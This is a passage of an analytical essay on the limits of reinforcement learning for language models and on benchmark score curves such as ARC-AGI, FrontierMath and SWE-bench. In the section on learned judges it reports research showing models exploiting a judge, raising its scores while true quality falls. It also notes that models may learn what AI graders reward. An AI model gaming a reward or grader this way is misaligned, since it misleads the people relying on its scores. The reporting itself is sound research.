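In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, varying the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 2,048. Each number of attempts produced its own S-curve. With few attempts, the models improved quickly but levelled off early. With more, they needed more compute before they improved much, but they kept improving for longer. As compute grew, the best score therefore came from settings with progressively more attempts, much as one engine replaced another in the airspeed record.

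More attempts were especially useful on problems that the models had rarely solved before training. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 16 attempts include at least one success only 15% of the time, but 512 attempts do so 99% of the time. This succession of curves also ended at 512 attempts, beyond which the best score no longer improved. On the hard problems, the limit came at a smaller number. The researchers argue that a limit is to be expected while the starting model and the set of problems stay the same. To go further, a developer would have to change at least one of them.

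## Reinforcement learning: what limits it across model generations

Each generation of models usually starts RL from a better pretrained model, with new training problems and more compute, so a ceiling in one run doesn't show how far RL can go over several years. Researchers have proposed other limits that might persist across generations. RL may only bring out abilities that the pretrained model already has. It learns little from each attempt, its compute can't keep growing as fast as it did at first, and its gains may not carry over to tasks that no program can check.

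### Whether RL adds new abilities

Much of this debate depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A success rate of 1% therefore gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. In practice, researchers make n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n would include a correct one:

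pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

They then average the result over all problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RL on maths, coding and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original "base" models generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition maths problems that the team kept out of training.

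| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 maths contest, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. To check whether the base model had guessed, the team also read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems. On one test, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems.

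Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. They suggest that pretraining makes RL possible but also limits it. A program can learn the board game Go starting from random moves, but random text almost never solves a maths problem, so a language model has to begin with attempts that resemble its pretraining text. Attempts that stray far from that text usually fail, and RL then makes them even rarer.

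Later work on small models supports parts of this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved every one within 64 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed which answers a model gave, but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

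Even if this account is right, RL is still useful, because people usually want one answer, and 256 attempts help only if someone can recognise the correct one. But if RL can only make existing solutions more likely, its gains should stop once the model reliably solves everything the base model could solve occasionally.

*ProRL*, published in May 2025 by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, challenged that conclusion. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems, including logic puzzles. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes the model's result on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters as evidence that RL can extend a model's abilities on tasks where the base model does poorly. It also tested the idea on invented families of problems that required unfamiliar strategies. A model trained with RL in stages solved every problem in one family.

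Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* how a model can gain abilities while its pass@256 falls. If a model solves a problem once in 8 training attempts, its chance of a success in 256 attempts is already almost 100%, so further training on that problem can't improve pass@256. The training can still make the model rely on fewer kinds of solution, which hurts its performance on other problems. In their main experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 on two maths tests from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

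The team then tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary RL, the model learned to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Some of this change could be chance, because a model with a 0.1% success rate will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. Their other experiment is more convincing. When the team trained only on problems with no success in 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on hard tests. The model would have learned nothing from those problems under GRPO, but this method penalised every failed attempt, which made other solutions more likely.

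But the gains were small. The team's final method raised pass@256 on a 2025 maths contest from 53% to 63%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other tests it gained at most 0.4 percentage points.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got larger gains by adding help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model could solve only after many attempts or not at all, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions, then applied RL to a wider set of problems. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Some of this gain probably comes from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions expands what a model can solve. A developer with a suitable teacher apparently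 needs only a few dozen examples.

RL can also make new problems solvable without teaching any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If a solution has 30 independent steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it will succeed about once in 44,000 attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will succeed about once in 5. That is a nearly 10,000-fold improvement on a problem that the base model would almost certainly have failed 256 times in a row, though a sceptic could say that the base model already had the ability because its chance of success was never zero.

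The evidence supports a narrow version of the claim by Yue and colleagues, that ordinary RL with few attempts per problem mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, at least in the small models that academics can afford to train. This doesn't mean the base model sets a fixed limit, because more reliable steps can combine into longer solutions, and a developer can add new problems or a teacher.

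### How little each attempt teaches

A pass/fail reward gives the model at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A predictable answer carries less. With a success rate of p, the average information per attempt is

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
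| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 bits |

Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) compares how much information a model learns per token in RL and in pretraining. Late in pretraining, a model can learn up to about 3 bits from each token it predicts. In RL, it may have to write 10,000 tokens to learn one bit, which is 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an AI agent needs about a million tokens for a software task of an hour or two. At that length, pretraining provides about three million times as much information per token.

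The gap widens as tasks get longer. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the task, doubling the length doubles the compute needed for each bit. An agent that learned only from whether a month-long project succeeded would get at most one bit from the month's work.

Ord warns against reading too much into these numbers. They are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from pretraining than the text allows. Some bits are also more useful than others. A model learns very little from the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while learning that an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task. RL has produced large gains in maths and programming, so we cannot use the number of bits to predict how much a model will improve.

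Developers can also get more information from each attempt, for example by giving partial credit for each test that a program passes. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. A few bits can be enough when complete successes are too rare to learn from. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the team first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards.

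A graded curriculum keeps the success rate away from 0% and 100%. Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed before its first success. They removed easy problems as the model improved, but kept some when most of the others were too hard, so that some attempts would still succeed. A curriculum helps less with reliability. To improve from 99% to 99.9%, a model may have to practise tasks that it nearly always gets right, and each attempt then yields 0.08 bits of information or less.

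Developers can also train a judge, a model that grades whole attempts or individual steps. A judge can give more detailed feedback than a pass/fail check and can grade work that has no automatic check. But RL may then find answers that score higher with the judge without being any better. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this in 2022 by treating one judge as the true standard and training a second to imitate it. When they optimised answers against the imitation, its scores kept rising, while the scores from the true standard rose at first and then fell. DeepSeek avoided learned judges on reasoning tasks when it trained its R1 model because it feared the same problem.

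### What more RL compute costs

Developers can improve a reasoning model by training it with more RL or by letting it think for longer when someone uses it. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares the two using OpenAI's charts for o1. A hundred times more thinking raised accuracy on a maths contest from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times more compute. The rate was roughly the same in a later chart that included o3, where accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

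Ord combined this with estimates of how thinking time compares with pretraining. He estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain that earlier GPT models got from a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

RL nevertheless seemed to require little compute at first because developers were using so little for it. The table shows how total training compute changes with each tenfold increase in RL compute, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

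| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the total, while the last multiplies it by more than nine. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that after one more tenfold increase, scaling RL would no longer be cheap.

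Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had reached a similar conclusion in May 2025. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart, while the total compute for the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. RL compute could grow faster than the total while it was a small part of it, but not once it made up most of it. Epoch AI expected RL to reach that share within perhaps a year. Its estimates were rough because few developers had published figures. DeepSeek seemed to have used about 20% as much compute on RL for R1 as on pretraining, and Microsoft less than 0.01% as much for one of its small models.

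Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replied to Ord. It accepted that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. But it considered the 10,000-fold figure weak, because Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one published comparison, the ScaleRL recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same proportional increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

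Results that require long reasoning also get cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that with about 5 million tokens. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. That may be too optimistic because the estimate relies on benchmarks, where small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to look better than they are.

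The arithmetic about RL's share of compute holds whichever estimate of the slope is right. A developer can increase a small RL budget tenfold in a few months, but it can't expand its total computing capacity that fast. How much this slows progress depends on how much the algorithms improve. Algorithms mattered from the start, as Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to a new training method and not to much more training compute.

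### Whether the boost was temporary

If progress sped up because RL started from a tiny base, it should slow once RL takes up a large share of compute. That slowdown could have begun in 2026, based on 2025 estimates by Ord and Epoch AI.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected that greatly scaled-up RL might produce a large jump in 2025. In August, his *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reported that no such jump had come. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. But the data also fitted a single jump when o3 came out, followed by growth at close to the old rate. Greenblatt forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

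METR then revised its tasks and estimates, and recent growth looked faster. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, or growth of about 10 times a year, compared with about 3.3 times a year at the older seven-month doubling time. The post's author expected growth to return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027, as RL became a sizeable share of compute. Even if the faster growth is temporary, two years of it would leave time horizons about ten times longer than the slower rate would have.

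Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the slowdown had already begun. One pointed out that the 80% time horizon had barely moved after GPT-4, risen steeply as developers scaled up RL, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. A one-off boost would produce this pattern. The 50% time horizon did not slow in the same way, but another commenter said some METR staff suspected that measurement noise had inflated its latest values. Greenblatt had already warned that METR's tasks might not accurately measure time horizons longer than about 8 hours.

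Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The index still showed no slowdown by September 2026. Models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year, but the difference probably overstates the effect of RL, because developers put most of their effort into reasoning models. The speed-up may also have started before reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024.

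However, a steady overall trend does not show that RL kept up its pace. OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall quickly again in early 2026, so better pretraining may have made up for smaller gains from RL, and may also have made RL more productive. Outsiders can't separate these effects because the leading developers do not publish how they divide their compute. The prediction that RL compute would have to grow more slowly remains sound, but the predicted slowdown in AI progress as a whole had not appeared by September 2026. Some of the forecasts also allowed for a slowdown in 2027, and this evidence doesn't cover that year.

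### Tasks without a checker

Ord suspects that the main drawback of RL's inefficiency is a loss of breadth. Pretraining covers nearly every subject people write about, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 discovered abilities the developers had not planned. RL improves the skills a developer chooses to train. DeepMind hoped that its game-playing system would use what it had learned from one Atari game in others, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If language models behave similarly, rising scores in maths and programming will be poor evidence of progress in other work.

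Experiments with language models show uneven carry-over between areas. In July 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that had improved at maths had gained little elsewhere. When the team trained one model on maths alone, RL carried over to other areas fairly well, but training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse in those areas.

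How much RL helps also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on six kinds of problem. Performance on maths, coding and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved even when the RL used problems from other areas. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the RL used problems of the same kind. A program can check the answers to all of these problems, so the study doesn't show whether RL carries over to work without checkable answers, such as judging a business plan.

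Results from 2026 add a reason for caution. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short RL runs mostly taught models to format their answers, and that only longer training added some reasoning ability. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the base model's scores rose on every test when they accepted a correct answer anywhere in its output, not only in the expected place. Learning to put an answer in the expected place will not help a model write an essay or a research plan.

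Learned judges let developers train on such tasks directly. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI gave a judge a separate checklist for each medical or science question. Models trained this way did better on a medical test than models trained on a judge's single overall rating. But an AI judge with a checklist also graded the test, so the models may partly have learned what such judges reward. Blind ratings by doctors would have been a stronger test.

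Epoch AI, in its reply to Ord, says that much of the work since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to areas beyond maths and coding. This can widen what models do well even if gains in one area carry over little to others, but each new area needs its own problems and its own way of grading them.

### Which limits are ceilings and which are prices

The limit that Yue and colleagues found applies to a particular training recipe, and more spending on that recipe can't get past it. A method that learns only by comparing attempts gains nothing from more of the same training if every attempt fails. Across model generations, more spending is likelier to get past the limit, because developers can pay for a better pretrained model, more attempts per problem, or a stronger model to act as a teacher. A teacher is the least certain of these options for the most advanced models, which may have no stronger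 model to learn from.

Each attempt at a task gives the model little information to learn from, and that information costs more to obtain as tasks get longer. Training on projects that take months could become too expensive, unless partial credit or training on shorter tasks works well. More spending can in principle address this problem and the overall cost of RL compute. But the rapid early growth in RL compute must eventually slow, because one part of a budget can't grow faster than the whole for long.

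The lack of a reliable way to check answers comes closest to being a lasting limit. When a reward favours wrong answers, extra compute makes the model better at producing them. Better judges could raise that limit, but experiments so far don't show by how much, because most of them test models on work that someone already knows how to grade.

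## Hard test sets that resisted and then fell

If reinforcement learning had hit a lasting limit, it should show on problems that AI finds hard. Since 2019, researchers have built several test sets from problems that people could solve and AI systems at the time could not. Scores on some of these tests stayed near zero and then climbed almost to 100%, in one case within months. Plotted over time, the scores on each of them look like an S-curve, but much of that shape comes from how the tests are scored.

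### Why a capped score traces an S

A single test distinguishes models only over a limited range of ability. Its scores therefore stay near 0% at first, rise steeply once models reach the level most of the questions require, and flatten near 100%, however fast the models are improving.

The table applies the formula that Ho and colleagues use, score = σ(α · (C − D)), to three invented histories. In each, the model's ability relative to the test, α · (C − D), rises from −4 to 4 in four years.

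| Year | Steady progress | Progress speeds up | Progress slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 12% | 2.9% | 38% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 88% |
| 3 | 88% | 62% | 97% |
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

All three scores must level off after year 4, including the one for models that are improving faster than ever.

The logit removes most of this effect. For a score p, written as a fraction, it is

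logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Taking the logit of a score reverses σ and gives α · (C − D), so steady progress becomes a straight line. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Scores below 50% have the corresponding negative values, so 10% has −2.2. Each increase of 1 in the logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

The next table converts the scores of four OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize runs the test. The figures come from the blogger ddxgz, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and a post that Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

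| Model | Release (2026) | Score | Gain in percentage points | Logit | Gain in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% | | −5.4 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.4 | −2.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 54.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 7.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

September's gain was much larger than July's in percentage points, but the two were equal on the logit scale. July's and November's gains were similar in percentage points, but July's was almost nine times larger on the logit scale. The cap therefore doesn't explain the slowdown in November, although one small step between two closely related models is weak evidence about the trend.

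The conversion is approximate. The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how few actions a model needs, so it isn't just the share of correct answers. ARC Prize changed its standard prompt around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new prompt explicitly allowed models to carry notes from one move to the next, which may account for part of the July gain.

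### The record

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder puzzles. Between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The human score of 100% is therefore a group result, and one person working alone might score much less. For ARC-AGI-3, Chollet (2026) reports that people can solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

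The table also includes Tier 4, the research-level part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath.

| Test | Early score | In between | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20%, 2020 | 39%, June 2024; 87.5%, December 2024 | 98.5%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | about 3%, May 2025 | 37.6%, late 2025; 95%, September 2026 | 95.8%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), standard harness | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 |
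| FrontierMath Tier 4 (2025) | about 5%, July 2025 | | 97.6%, September 2026 |

The last figure, for GPT-6 Astra, comes from Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%.

The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of Tier 4. The first used the original 50 problems, and the second used a corrected set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had errors, and every right answer to those problems had been marked wrong, correcting them would have raised a score of 5% to only about 9%.

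### What broke the stall on ARC-AGI-1

A program that searched through combinations of handwritten grid operations won the first ARC competition in 2020 with about 20%. Developers scaled up pretraining enormously over the next four years, but this barely helped with these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024.

The long stall was partly due to neglect. In June 2024, ARC Prize opened a competition with more than a million dollars in prizes. According to ARC Prize headlines, the record was 39% that month and passed 40% in July. By November the best entries had reached about 55%, mainly by training a model further on each puzzle's examples before it answered.

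The larger jump came in December 2024, when an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%. On the logit scale, the score rose 4.1 units from GPT-4o to o3 and another 0.8 with the extra compute. The new training method seems to have mattered more than the extra compute per answer, but the two can't be fully separated. Even the lower-compute run made six attempts at each puzzle and used tens of thousands of tokens per attempt, most of which would have been wasted on a model that RL had not trained to reason at length.

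OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 used much less compute and scored 53% at its medium setting, still far above GPT-4o. The practice puzzles and the heavy use of compute therefore explain some of December's result, but not the jump from earlier models.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that any one model's scores typically level off as it gets more time to reason. A new model can then start a higher curve, as happened with reinforcement learning (RL) recipes.

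### What broke it on ARC-AGI-3

The gain may have come partly from the model and partly from its harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can see and remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work.

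GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best score in the standard harness at maximum effort. Better memory helped this model more than longer reasoning did. It achieved its adapter scores without programming tools. ARC Prize tested it separately in a harness where it could run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers and other small programs for individual games.

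But memory can't explain the whole rise. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same two features, retained reasoning and compressed histories, tripled GPT-5.6's score. Tripling Sol's 7.8% would give about 23%, far below 99.9%. The score also rose by a large amount between those two models on the standard harness, which gives all developers' models the same interface.

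A harness can contain the skill that a test is meant to measure. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists a harness built to include as much human intelligence as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026. A more ordinary harness with memory and code execution scored 5.2% a month later.

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation. The like-for-like rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is better evidence of progress in the model itself, while the 99.9% adapter score is closer to what a customer could get.

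The cost per game continued to fall after the adapter score reached its cap. Astra's 99.9% run in September cost about $340 per game across the 55 games in ARC Prize's unpublished test set. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November for about $75 per game, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for about $27. Human testers cost roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Tests that have moved more slowly

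Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Specialists wrote them, and the organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. OpenAI's o1 scored about 9% when the exam came out in January 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools that November, a gain of 1.8 logit units in ten months. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% in May to 37.6% at the end of the year, according to ARC Prize (2025). That gain of 3.0 logit units in about seven months was more than twice as fast as the gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

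Breadth is one likely reason. ARC puzzles all have the same format, so a developer can generate millions of practice puzzles and check the answers automatically. But practice on a question about hummingbird anatomy does little to help a model answer one about ancient inscriptions, and reasoning can't fully replace a fact the model never learned.

Errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam can also make scores level off below 100%, because a model loses points for correct answers that the key marks wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and uses one called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

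OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI agent can carry out long jobs on an ordinary computer. Progress on it has been slower when only fully completed jobs count. One failed step can make a whole job count as failed, so scores for full completion stay low for longer than partial scores and can then rise quickly. A low score is weak evidence that an approach has reached its limit unless the success rate per step has also stopped improving.

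The same effect appears on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

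The gaps are larger on work tasks. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The tests that fell quickly had short, self-contained problems with one checkable answer, the kind of task reinforcement learning suits best. Fast progress on them is therefore poor evidence about AI's progress on work that takes many steps or covers many fields.

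### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, is an example of a test whose scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model has to repair a fault in a project's code, and automatic tests then check the repair. The problems and the original repairs are on the internet, where AI developers collect training text, so a model may have seen the answers during training.

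In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it no longer measured coding ability well. The company found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes, which lowers scores.

Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. If no model could pass them honestly, the real ceiling would be about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. That gain is 0.35 logit units if the ceiling is 100%, which looks like a stall, but about 1.2 units if the ceiling is 84%. The 84% ceiling is only an estimate, because a faulty test may sometimes accept a good repair, but the comparison shows how faulty problems can make improving models seem to have reached a plateau.

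Leaks matter less for tests whose answers stay hidden. ARC Prize bases its main scores on unpublished puzzles, although companies receive the questions when it tests their models over the internet. Leaks are harder to rule out for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for it and has many of its problems and solutions. But in January 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have than on the others, which is the opposite of what leaked solutions would have produced.

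### Why quick gains were likely anyway

Developers also train for well-known tests without seeing the answers, and can practise on puzzles similar to those in ARC, for example. The best check for a general speed-up is a test that few developers target, but the evidence from such tests is weaker. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared progress on four measures. Progress on three sped up when reasoning models arrived, but all three focus heavily on maths and programming.

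The fourth was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. That may be because RL had not focused on such a restricted setting. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a moderate speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

The way organisers choose questions creates a further bias. Suppose they keep only questions that a model gets wrong in one attempt. A question that the model would get right one time in five has an 80% chance of being kept. When they test the same model again, it will solve about a fifth of such questions without having improved. Organisers also tend to choose questions just beyond the reach of current models, because impossible questions are no use for comparing models. Models will then start to solve many of these questions at about the same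 time.

New tests are still built from questions that current models get wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions of this kind, and reports that leading models had already made significant progress on the test in six months.

This bias makes fast gains on a new test unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why AI overtook people in how few actions it needs to solve an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize had expected people to keep that advantage even after AI could solve the games. In the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

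Each ARC test also fell faster than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months if we count adapter scores. The shorter times may not mean that progress accelerated, because models were already stronger when each new test came out, and developers were paying more attention to the series by then.

### The cross-check without a cap

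The Epoch Capabilities Index has no upper limit and combines many tests, so one targeted or faulty test has less influence on it. Epoch AI fitted the index's best scores up to December 2025 with two straight lines that meet in April 2024. These scores rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

The speed-up is fairly well supported, but its size and date are not. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier pace for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Part of the difference in pace comes from a quiet period after GPT-4, which led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

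Since then the pace has been steady. In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, the best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, or just under 15 points a year in both intervals. In late August no model had beaten June's score, which was by then 2.5 points below the trend line, and this might have looked like a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167, against a trend value of 165.3. Anthropic's own version of the index rose faster in early 2026, which Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks may reflect a larger share of programming and agent tasks.

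Scores on a single test can rise suddenly while the index rises steadily. Between May 2025 and September 2026, the best index score rose by about 20 points, while the ARC-AGI-2 score rose by 6.4 logit units. At those rates, a test score would go from 10% to 90% in about a year, while the index gained 14 points.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than this can explain. The index rose by about 8 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. At ARC-AGI-2's ratio, that would have raised the standard ARC-AGI-3 score from 0.43% to about 6%, but it rose to 62.7%. The games may be unusually similar in difficulty, so that many became solvable at once, or OpenAI may have made a specific advance in exploring unfamiliar settings. Training aimed at such games would have the same effect. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

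The index also becomes less precise as more models score near 100% on its component tests. Epoch AI's 90% interval was about 3 points wide for o3 in April 2025 and more than 6 points wide for the best model of June 2026. At the current pace, 6 points is about five months of progress, so a slowdown that began in the summer of 2026 could still be too small to detect.

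## Telling an exponential from an S-curve before it bends

Until growth comes close to its ceiling, an exponential and many different S-curves fit the measurements about equally well, so it is easy to miss an early slowdown or to see one that isn't there. The best-known debate about the shape of AI progress is largely about how to fit a curve to such data, in this case METR's time horizons.

### What early data can show

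In this invented example, all three paths start at 1 and at first double every period.

| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

When the exponential has reached x, a logistic curve with ceiling L has reached x / (1 + (x − 1)/L). Its percentage shortfall roughly equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is only one doubling behind. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only 3.3 doublings.

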